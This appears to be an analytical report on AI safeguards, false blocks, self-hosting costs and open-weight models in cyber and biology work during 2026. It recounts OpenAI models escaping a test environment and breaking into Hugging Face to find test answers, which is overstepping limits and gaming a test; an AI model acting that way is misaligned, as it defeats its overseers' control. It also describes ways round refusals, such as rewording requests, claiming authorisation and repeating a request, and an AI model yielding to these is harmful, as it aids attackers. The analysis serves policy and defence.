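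Mythos 5.1 scores five points higher than Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which roughly indicates how much performance looser safeguards can recover. But an engineer who loses those five points has no security work to describe on an application, so would have little chance of approval. Verification wouldn't help callers to the vaccination assistant either, because nobody would expect them to upload a passport first, so only a better filter can help.

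Approval also does little to prevent delays or unexplained changes. Checks still run on approved traffic, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A security firm that builds its service around Red Team Access depends on both the filter and its own membership, and it could lose that membership because of one employee's misuse or a mistaken flag.

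## Whether blocked customers move to open-weight models

A customer that fails verification, or needs help to get an application through, can look for a model elsewhere. Open-weight models avoid provider safeguards most completely, because the customer can download and run them without a provider's filter. Critics of mandatory safeguards often cite Hugging Face, which turned to an open-weight model during a break-in in July 2026.

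### The Hugging Face investigation

That month, Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous system of AI agents had got into its network. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder uploaded a dataset that ran hidden commands on a processing machine. The intruder then took control of the machine, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

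The company closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines, and also had to work out what the intruder had touched. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events. The security team wanted AI agents to read all of it, reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

The team first tried leading models behind commercial APIs. The log was full of live attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face didn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If that's right, these were false blocks under Anthropic's July list for Fable 5. The task was benign, although much of the text came from an attack that the list would prohibit.

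The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Most of the time saved presumably came from using AI agents at all, and Hugging Face didn't say how much time it had lost to the blocked attempts. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

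On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had wrongly assumed that the intruder was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with reduced refusals and without its usual classifiers. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. The incident is therefore poor evidence about which models criminals choose, although it is still good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a defender.

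In its disclosure, Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure, but added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Four days later, its chief executive, Delangue, went further and called the leading companies' proprietary models dangerous to rely on during an attack, because they might refuse to examine malicious code or flag the defender's account, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*.

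Hugging Face had a clear business interest in open models. On the day of Delangue's interview, its blog carried *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide to self-hosting for security teams. But OpenAI, a competitor, gave the central claim some support by confirming that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies' teams made contact.

Hugging Face did not abandon hosted models either. OpenAI, which had itself caused the incident, gave Hugging Face verified access through Trusted Access for Cyber within days, and Hugging Face's staff began using OpenAI's models to improve their defences. In this case, the best-known one of a customer being driven to an open-weight model, the customer moved only one task.

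### Why customers choose open models

The incident revived fears that American safeguards would send customers to Chinese competitors. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 had climbed rapidly in the usage charts of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, thought the safeguards were creating a "competitive opening", though he favoured better access rules over removing the safeguards.

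GLM-5.2's rise on OpenRouter is weak evidence that false blocks drove customers to it, because developers who never asked about security also had a good reason to try it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on agent tasks and cost roughly half as much to run.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, while the export controls made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone. Some early users may have wanted a model that no government could withdraw overnight. Eliminating mistakes by Anthropic's classifiers would not remove that concern.

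The charts also don't measure whether blocked customers move to open-weight models. They include customers who use GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, who still send requests to somebody else's servers, but omit companies that run the model in-house, as Hugging Face did. Any increase they show could come from new projects as easily as from customers leaving Anthropic or OpenAI.

Engineers who run their own models often give reasons unrelated to safeguards. CNCF's *Running a self-hosted LLM in Kubernetes with vLLM* (2026), a technical guide from a cloud software foundation, mentions predictable costs at high volumes, control over response times, and rules about where data may be stored. Others want to retrain a model on their own data, which they can do freely only if they have its weights.

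A useful test of why a customer left is whether it would return if the provider eliminated false blocks. A company that left because of price, privacy, customisation or fear of a sudden cut-off would stay away. A security team whose logs kept getting blocked might return, unless it had also come to prefer keeping its data in-house. Hugging Face had both reasons, and it did not disclose whether either alone would have been enough.

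None of this evidence isolates the effect of false blocks. Researchers could measure it using Anthropic's changes to Fable 5's classifiers, because the model stayed the same while blocks on coding rose in July and blocks on everyday biology fell in August.

Suppose a researcher had records from a service like OpenRouter. If biology-related customers sent 20% of their requests to open-weight models before the August update and 17% afterwards, while other customers went from 20% to 21%, the update would seem to have drawn about four percentage points of biology-related customers' requests back from open-weight models. The July change would be harder to study because Fable 5 returned from its suspension on the same day and the open-weight Kimi K3 came out two weeks later, which gave coding customers other reasons to switch in either direction.

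### Easier ways out

A blocked customer can try several cheaper options before buying a server. The simplest is to use an older model from the same provider, and fallback makes the switch automatic. The customer keeps its contract and most of its code but loses the newer model's abilities on the blocked work.

Blocked customers may not need an open-weight model, because another provider may refuse different requests. In the protein-design test by Weidener and colleagues, a designer who switched from Claude Opus 4.7 to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would have avoided most of the refusals. However, the new provider could later tighten its filters too.

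A customer can also pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model. The customer then avoids the cost of hardware and can easily change hosts if one adds filters. But requests still leave the customer's network, so this wouldn't have given Hugging Face the privacy it valued.

The remaining option is to keep a local model in reserve and send it only the requests that the hosted model blocks. CNCF describes a similar hybrid as a practical middle ground, with open models used for high-volume or sensitive work and hosted services for the rest. This made particular sense for a security team in the summer of 2026 because GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback. The team could send its blocked requests to GLM-5.2 with little loss of quality and still use Fable 5 for everything else.

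A provider may not notice when customers keep using its model but send blocked requests to an open-weight one. Its customer numbers stay the same, and it loses only the revenue from the blocked requests, many of which it wasn't charging for.

### Hardware and staff

The news site Forkast reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. All of them have to fit in the computer's memory. Each parameter takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, the format in which developers commonly publish models, one byte if the operator compresses it to 8 bits, and half a byte at 4 bits, according to Tracecat's *Air gapped*, documentation for a security-automation product.

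GLM-5.2 therefore needs about 1,488 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits, 744 at 8 bits and 372 at 4 bits. The DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop machine for running AI models, has 128 gigabytes. Three of them could hold the 4-bit version, but that would leave only 12 gigabytes for the text being processed and everything else, which is too little for long attack logs. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure estimated that four would be enough, which would leave 140 gigabytes.

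A model that fits into memory can still be slow, and heavy compression can make its answers worse. Hugging Face had the hardware and expertise to avoid most of these compromises. Another reader asked whether smaller companies without such hardware could usefully analyse an attack at all.

Bianco considers building a model unrealistic for most security teams. Running a downloaded one is much easier, but someone still has to install it, update the software around it and fix it when it fails, including at night.

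Whoever runs the model also becomes responsible for security. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in the state, tells firms with self-managed AI tools that they must secure the environment, control who has access, divide up their networks and carefully validate any open-weight model they use. A firm that uses a hosted service can leave much of this to the provider. For a two-lawyer practice, a few blocked requests a month may be much less trouble than doing this work itself.

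### Refusals inside the model

Self-hosting removes the provider's classifiers, but the downloaded model may still refuse requests because of its training. Lawyers who work on criminal cases are a good test because their files describe a lot of violence and often are too confidential to send to an outside company. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court built an internal model to give its staff an alternative to ChatGPT.

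*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) studies four small open-weight models that such lawyers might use. Each model has about 8 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card. The researchers asked the models 1,000 harmless questions that sound harmful, on subjects such as violence and illegal acts. They asked each question on its own, and then again with an introduction in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or a supreme court's legal counsel.

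The introductions made three of the models refuse significantly more often. The fourth, Qwen 3, refused only 21 of the 1,000 questions without an introduction, and its refusal rate changed little with one. Gemma 4 and Apertus refused more often when the user claimed a legal role than when the user told them to ignore their usual restrictions. The students in the cyber-defence competition were also refused more often when they mentioned that they had permission.

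The researchers then asked the models to extract the key information from 1,652 paragraphs in the factual sections of 200 real Swiss criminal judgments. The table gives the share of paragraphs each model refused, first without an introduction and then with the supreme court introduction.

| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 18.8% → 69.0% | 12.5% → 23.4% | 25.6% → 28.5% |
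| Apertus | 1.4% → 3.9% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 0.8% → 2.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.5% → 0.1% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.2% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.4% |

If a court had installed Llama 3.1 and introduced itself politely in English, the model would have refused more than two thirds of its requests, a far higher rate than most API customers face. Gemma or Qwen would have refused almost none. The choice of model mattered much more than the decision to self-host, and an institution that tested Llama or Apertus only in German could have underestimated the problem.

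These rates are somewhat uncertain because Kucherenko and colleagues counted refusals with another language model and lists of typical phrases, which can misjudge evasive answers. They also used public judgments, and the confidential files that lawyers most want to keep in-house may be more graphic. They didn't test large models like GLM-5.2.

Larger open models vary just as widely in how often they refuse. In the protein-design test, Mistral Large 3 refused almost none of the benign requests and Kimi K2.6 refused nearly all of them. Some of Kimi's refusals might have come from a hosting provider's filter, and those would disappear if a customer ran the model on its own server.

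A self-hosting customer has remedies that an API customer lacks. It can compare several models on its own files before choosing one, and that model won't change until the customer replaces it. If an introduction causes refusals, the customer can delete it. The customer can also remove the model's safety training, but would then need to set limits for its own staff.

### The capability gap and doubts about Chinese models

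How much a customer loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on the work. For security work, the loss had become small by the summer. Axios reported in June that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had evaluated GLM-5.2 and found it on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities.

GLM-5.3 came closer still, scoring 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On ExploitBench, which tests the development of working exploits, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested. These results deserve some caution because Z.ai was testing its own model. If it tested the American models with standard safeguards, blocks could also have lowered those models' scores, though a customer with the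 same safeguards would have got the same poor results.

Anthropic, which has no commercial reason to praise Z.ai, agrees that GLM-5.3 is strong. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare its ability to build complete exploits with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier. They warn mainly about attackers but accept that defenders can benefit too. A five-month lag could matter to someone looking for vulnerabilities that the newest models can already find, though it would hardly matter to someone reading logs.

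Biologists seem to have less reason to expect an equal substitute. If Anthropic was right that some of Fable 5's biological capabilities were unavailable elsewhere, a drug designer whom its classifier blocked from using them could not have got the same help from an open-weight model.

The strongest open models for security work are Chinese, which puts some customers off. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Running such a model in-house stops data from going to China, but it doesn't make the model's code more secure. The finding is a year old and concerns a different company's model, so it is a reason to test GLM for the same fault, not to assume GLM has it.

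Access to open-weight models isn't guaranteed either. In July the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*. A ban couldn't erase copies that companies had already downloaded, but few regulated businesses would keep using a prohibited model. Customers who leave one company over its access rules may also have to wait for another to relax its own. In August Axios reported that Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. By late September Anthropic was describing it as released without meaningful safeguards.

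### How many false blocks would pay for a server

Suppose that a security team keeps its hosted model and buys or rents a second system only for requests that the provider wrongly blocks. The number of false blocks a month at which the second system pays for itself is:

*n* = (*H* + *S*) / (*f* × *c*)

Here *H* is the monthly cost of hardware, *S* the monthly cost of staff time to maintain it, *c* the cost of one false block, and *f* the share of blocked requests that the local model can handle well enough.

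A small team could buy a machine able to run GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller and faster version of GLM-5.3, for an estimated $5,000 to $15,000, according to *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026). Spread over three years, that is $139 to $417 a month. Renting hardware costs $400 a month for a model with 7 billion parameters and up to $30,000 a month for one with more than 100 billion, according to *Self-Hosting AI Models*, a guide by the software consultancy Infinum.

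The other numbers are assumptions. An analyst costs $60 an hour and loses 15 minutes to each false block, so *c* is $15. The smaller systems need 10 hours of upkeep a month and the largest needs 40. The GLM models can handle 80% of the blocked requests, but the 7-billion-parameter model can handle only 30%.

| System | Hardware per month | Staff per month | False blocks a month to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
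| GLM-5.3-flash on a $5,000 machine | $139 | $600 | 62 |
| GLM-5.3-flash on a $15,000 machine | $417 | $600 | 85 |
| Rented server, 7-billion-parameter model | $400 | $600 | 222 |
| Rented server, model the size of GLM-5.2 | $30,000 | $2,400 | 2,700 |

The figures leave out electricity. A model as large as GLM-5.2 may cost more than $30,000 a month, since it has several times 100 billion parameters. For the small machines, upkeep costs more than the hardware, so a company that already employs someone who can do it has an advantage.

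Ten analysts who each send 100 requests a day would send about 22,000 in a month of 22 working days. For them, the $15,000 machine pays for itself if the provider wrongly blocks about 0.4% of requests. The large server pays for itself at about 12%, close to the share that the older models refused in the student competition. A specialist security firm could plausibly have 12% of its requests wrongly blocked, but a company whose staff mostly write ordinary software almost certainly wouldn't.

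Renting an open-weight model by the request is cheaper than any of these. If connecting and testing the service takes 20 hours, the set-up costs $1,200. The team saves $12 on each false block it avoids, so it recovers that cost after 100 false blocks in total, before the small charge for requests. False blocks alone therefore rarely justify a large server unless the data is too sensitive to send to an outside service.

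A customer that also moves its ordinary traffic no longer has to pay for the API. The large server and its staff cost $32,400 a month, so a company that could use them to replace $50,000 a month of API spending would save $17,600 even if none of its requests had been blocked. A company that spends $25,000 would pay $7,400 more by switching, and would need to avoid about 620 false blocks a month to make up the difference. One that spends $5,000 would need to avoid nearly 2,300. By this estimate, false blocks determine whether to switch mainly for customers with mid-sized API bills, because the heaviest users would save money anyway and the lightest can't afford the server.

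These estimates assume that a false block wastes 15 minutes. A block during a break-in could cost far more, so even a company that is seldom attacked may want an open-weight model in reserve. It could rent the large server only when needed, for roughly $1,000 a day based on the $30,000 monthly price, though short rentals often cost more. If an hour's delay in finding stolen credentials would cost the company $5,000, three days' rental at that rate would pay for itself by saving 36 minutes. This works only if someone has chosen the model, tested it on old logs and written down how to start it before the attack, and if the cloud company has a server free that day.

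## What happens to the risk when use leaves the provider's servers

A security team can avoid a provider's filters by moving its blocked work to an open-weight model on its own server, but a criminal can download the same model and avoid them too. Whether the public ends up safer depends on who leaves the provider and what the open-weight model can do for them.

Self-hosting removes several protections at once:

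| Protection | On a provider's service | On the customer's own server |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time blocking | A classifier stops the request or the answer | None, unless the customer installs one |
| Misuse monitoring | The provider compares requests across sessions and accounts | The customer sees only its own users, and only if it keeps records |
| Account bans | The provider suspends a person or a whole organisation | The customer can remove a user, but nobody can remove the customer |
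| Updates after someone finds a weakness | The provider retrains its classifier and applies it to everyone | The customer has to learn of the weakness and fix it |
| Withdrawal | The provider can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |

In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute described most of these losses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and warned that they are permanent once a developer releases a model's weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse, but people with the weights can often undo that easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, declined a few of the institute's hacking tasks, testers got it to comply just by repeating the request.

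Some protection against misuse remains when customers rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. The host can monitor traffic and close accounts if it chooses to, but a customer it turns away can rent the same model from another host.

How much protection is lost depends on how well the provider's safeguards worked. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively, insisted he had authorisation, and got his answer, so an open-weight model would have saved him very little effort.

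Newer services resist jailbreaks better. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who leaves Astra therefore escapes much stronger safeguards than the Addis Ababa hacker would have.

### Honest firms and attackers

When a legitimate firm starts to self-host a model, its staff don't become more dangerous, but its users are no longer subject to the provider's safeguards. Suppose the hypothetical code-review tool has 10,000 users, two of whom want to break into other people's software. On a provider's API, a classifier might block those two, or the provider might use their safety identifiers to suspend them. On the firm's own server, only the protections the firm has built apply. The two users could have downloaded the model themselves, but a model the size of GLM-5.2 needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and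 the tool saves them the trouble and expense.

Stolen credentials for a self-hosted open-weight model are less of a worry than they may seem, because they give a thief free computing power and somewhere to hide but no capability he couldn't have downloaded. A verified account with a leading provider is more useful to him because it gives him access to a stronger model. However, the provider may notice the theft from unusual traffic, while a small firm hosting its own model probably won't.

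An intruder who takes over the firm's server can also use the model running on it, inside the firm's network and with no provider monitoring that use. The Addis Ababa hacker was already launching his attacks from a machine he had compromised.

A malicious user who chooses to switch to an open-weight model still has that model's capabilities. He can remove its refusals and retry as often as he likes without risking a ban. The provider also can no longer learn from his activity. Anthropic has promised to give the US government its threat intelligence reports before publishing them, but it can't observe attacks that don't use its models.

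### A simple model of the net effect

Stricter safeguards reduce harm overall if they prevent more harm among misusers who stay with the provider than they add among misusers who leave. Those who leave include people who misuse a firm's product after the firm has moved it to another model.

net harm prevented = *S* × (*m* − *t*) − *G* × (*o* − *m*)

*S* is the number of misusers who stay, and *G* is the number who go. The average harm per misuser is *m* on the hosted model with moderate safeguards, *t* on the same model with strict safeguards, and *o* on an open-weight model.

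Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 100 misusers and each would do 100 units of harm using the hosted model without safeguards. Moderate safeguards cut the harm per misuser to 40 units, and strict ones cut it to 10. When the provider switches from moderate to strict safeguards, 60 of the misusers leave and 40 stay.

| | Large capability gap | Small capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per misuser on the open-weight model | 20 | 90 |
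| Harm prevented among the 40 who stay | 40 × (40 − 10) = 1,200 | 40 × (40 − 10) = 1,200 |
| Harm added by the 60 who go | 60 × (20 − 40) = −1,200 | 60 × (90 − 40) = 3,000 |
| Net harm prevented | 2,400 | −1,800 |

If the open-weight model is much weaker than the provider's, strict safeguards reduce harm both from the people who stay and from those who leave, because the leavers can do less with the weaker model. The same safeguards increase total harm when the two models are close in ability. The columns differ only in the open-weight model's ability, and the safeguards leave total harm unchanged when a misuser can do 60 units of harm with that model.

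The small-gap result needs a qualification. If an attacker can do 90 units of harm with an open-weight model and only 40 with a moderately safeguarded one, a well-informed attacker would have left before the provider tightened anything. The strict safeguards therefore add harm only through the people who switch because of them. Each of these people adds 50 units, so the safeguards do net harm only if more than 24 people switch. If 50 of the 60 were already using open-weight models, the safeguards would cause only 10 to switch and would still prevent a net 700 units of harm.

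People who move to open-weight models because of the safeguards are likely to be poorly informed or lazy, or to be using a product whose maker switched models. Skilled criminals probably have an open-weight model already, so a provider could do more damage by driving away honest integrators than by driving away those criminals.

The model leaves out the harm false blocks do by slowing defenders, which would count against strict safeguards in both columns. It also treats *o* as a single number, but the gap is close to zero for some kinds of attack and very wide for others.

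### How far behind open-weight models are

Evaluators usually express the gap between open-weight and hosted models in months. They find the hosted model that an open-weight model matches and count the time between the two releases.

The AI Security Institute's July evaluation used 70 short hacking tasks and several cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the short tasks and Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier, on the ranges. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. A long run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, although DeepSeek got less far.

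Kimi K3 came out that same month and did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leaders. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it jointly with the British institute on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 also failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20. The American models ran without their usual safeguards, so these figures show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get from them.

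The Decoder suggests that safeguards may have helped maintain this gap. The White House has accused Kimi's maker, Moonshot AI, of training its model on Claude's answers. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so training on those answers would have improved Kimi's programming much more than its ability to write exploits. The simple model leaves out this plausible benefit of blocking, but if the benefit was real, it didn't last long. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own exploit test, and its October successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

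Britain's AI Security Institute confirmed the improvement in December. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models about equal on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi's weights in November, so the gap was about five months. The institute concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same while the capability available to everyone had risen. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer estimate for GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's cyber index.

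Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, so for about five months those safeguards kept the public from having its ability to attack networks like these three. That may have given defenders time to repair a good deal of software, but if the safeguards still block legitimate customers in December, they provide little protection against such attacks.

For some tasks, open-weight models were never behind the leading ones. Weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could also find the flaws that led to Fable 5's export controls. Fable 5 had written code to exploit one of those flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Uren argues that ordinary hacking no longer needs a leading model, and that the Addis Ababa hacker could have automated his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine.

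### What only the newest hosted models can do

Zero Energy, at the other extreme, is a simulated corporate network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model in July, never did. The institute compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 a week later and reported that neither had completed its hardest range.

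Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also lists reasons for caution: the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Real companies would be harder to attack, but the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is still striking.

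Tests on real software gave similar results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real systems. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" group. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench in September, while Kimi K3 had scored 32% in July.

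Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The gap between Astra and the alternatives is large, so an attacker blocked by Astra's safeguards has no equally capable model to switch to. For Astra, the left-hand column of the table is therefore the better guide.

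That advantage may be short-lived. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could match September's Astra between January and April 2027. The institute considers the future gap uncertain, and its results cover only hacking. If Anthropic is right that Fable 5 had biological capabilities unavailable elsewhere, the case for blocking may last longer in biology.

The gap in general ability is much smaller than the gap in hacking. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks above GPT-6 Astra on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. By Moonshot's own figures, it also beat Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, by 65.7% to 58.2%. A company that writes ordinary software could therefore switch to Kimi with little loss, while an attacker who wants to break into well-defended systems has good reason to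 stay and look for a jailbreak. False blocks on routine coding are most likely to drive away customers whose own work is harmless, and everyone who uses their products moves with them.

### What a provider can claim about safety

A provider can measure what happens on its own servers, show that its classifier stops a known attack, and invite outsiders to check. CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the July change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

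Anthropic's July classifier stops the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures how hard the model is to misuse with this technique, but not how much misuse takes place, because someone the classifier stopped could have taken the same code to Kimi K2.7. The figure would be the same whether every blocked user gave up or every one switched models.

Falling misuse figures are just as hard to interpret. If a provider catches 1,000 attempted cyberattacks a month before it tightens its safeguards and 400 afterwards, some attackers may have lost interest, moved to an open-weight model or learned to avoid detection. The provider can't tell from its records which of these happened.

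A provider can more safely claim that its service adds little to what attackers can already do. Anthropic argued this in June, when it wrote that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". This argument takes outside models into account, but the claim becomes easier to support every time a stronger open-weight model comes out, even if the provider's safeguards haven't improved and the world has become more dangerous.

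It also gives customers a fair argument for relaxing old blocks once anyone can download a model with the blocked capability. Anthropic's proposed scale for judging jailbreaks already measures how far each one takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A provider could apply the same test to its blocks whenever a major open-weight model appears, and publish the results. It might keep some blocks because its service is easier to use than a downloaded model, but it would then have to show that the convenience matters.

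### Protecting models that people run themselves

A firm that self-hosts can rebuild some of the provider's safeguards. It can put a classifier in front of the model, give each user a separate account, keep records and issue keys that expire quickly. It can also set the classifier's threshold to suit its work, which is probably why it left the provider. But it won't see an attack that someone spreads across several companies, and it has to learn about new jailbreaks on its own.

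The precautions that large companies describe mostly serve purposes other than preventing misuse. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs Chinese open-weight models only through approved American hosts that keep its data separate, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Thomson Reuters retrained Alibaba's Qwen to meet its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality, and runs it on its own infrastructure. Keeping data separate protects the company's secrets, but it wouldn't stop a customer who wanted to misuse the model.

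Developers can also try to make the weights themselves less dangerous. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before the open release. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's exploit test, so removing it lowered the released model's score by only 9.5 percentage points, to 81.0%. Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model that an attacker could download instead.

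Hosting companies may be a useful place for checks. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, which take up roughly 1,500 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. That would fill about twelve of Nvidia's small desktop machines, so most people who use the model, including criminals, will probably rent it. Hosts could then screen for the worst requests and close accounts, but there is little sign so far that they do. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute used the model through an API, where it refused no tasks and each successful attack cost about $42.

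The remaining approach is to assume that attackers will get these abilities and prepare for it. The AI Security Institute, like Google, treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Uren goes further and wants governments to put less effort into guardrails and more into securing their systems. Both plans depend on defenders being able to use the best models, so when safeguards block legitimate security work, defenders lose some of the time the safeguards give them.

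### Proposed limits on open-weight models

The US government has discussed much tougher measures than it has taken. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in July officials were considering regulatory pressure, purchasing restrictions and cybersecurity warnings to discourage the use of Chinese models. The year before, the Commerce Department had examined placing several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which would cut off American access to their technology without a licence. By 24 July, some listings seemed certain to Uren (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). He opposed an outright ban because open-weight models were doing security work, including for Hugging Face, that the American companies' guardrails prevented.

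AsiaOne reported that by 20 November officials had still not restricted or punished the Chinese AI companies. They were considering requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. The Department of Homeland Security had issued a narrower order in October that keeps DeepSeek and its models out of civilian federal purchasing. Brand and Lambert (2026) point out in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that it isn't clear how the order treats models that other companies have adapted from DeepSeek's.

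In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. It recommends building an American alternative, finding out which models are running where, sharing information about threats, penalising companies that copy American models illicitly, and agreeing rules with allies. None of these recommendations is binding yet.

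Most of these measures would affect honest firms much more than attackers. A bank would obey a ban and might give up a Chinese model to avoid the embarrassment of disclosing it, but a ransomware gang would do neither and would keep its copy. If the bank went back to a hosted American model, a provider's safeguards would cover its users again, which would reduce one source of risk. An American open-weight model would answer the committees' concerns about Chinese influence, but no provider would monitor its use either.

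Rules on releasing new weights could also constrain attackers, because nobody can download a model that its developer never publishes. China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. But the draft would approve open-source technologies automatically, so Brand and Lambert think the alarm about it was overblown. Even a strict version would leave Kimi K3.1 Pro and every earlier model in circulation.
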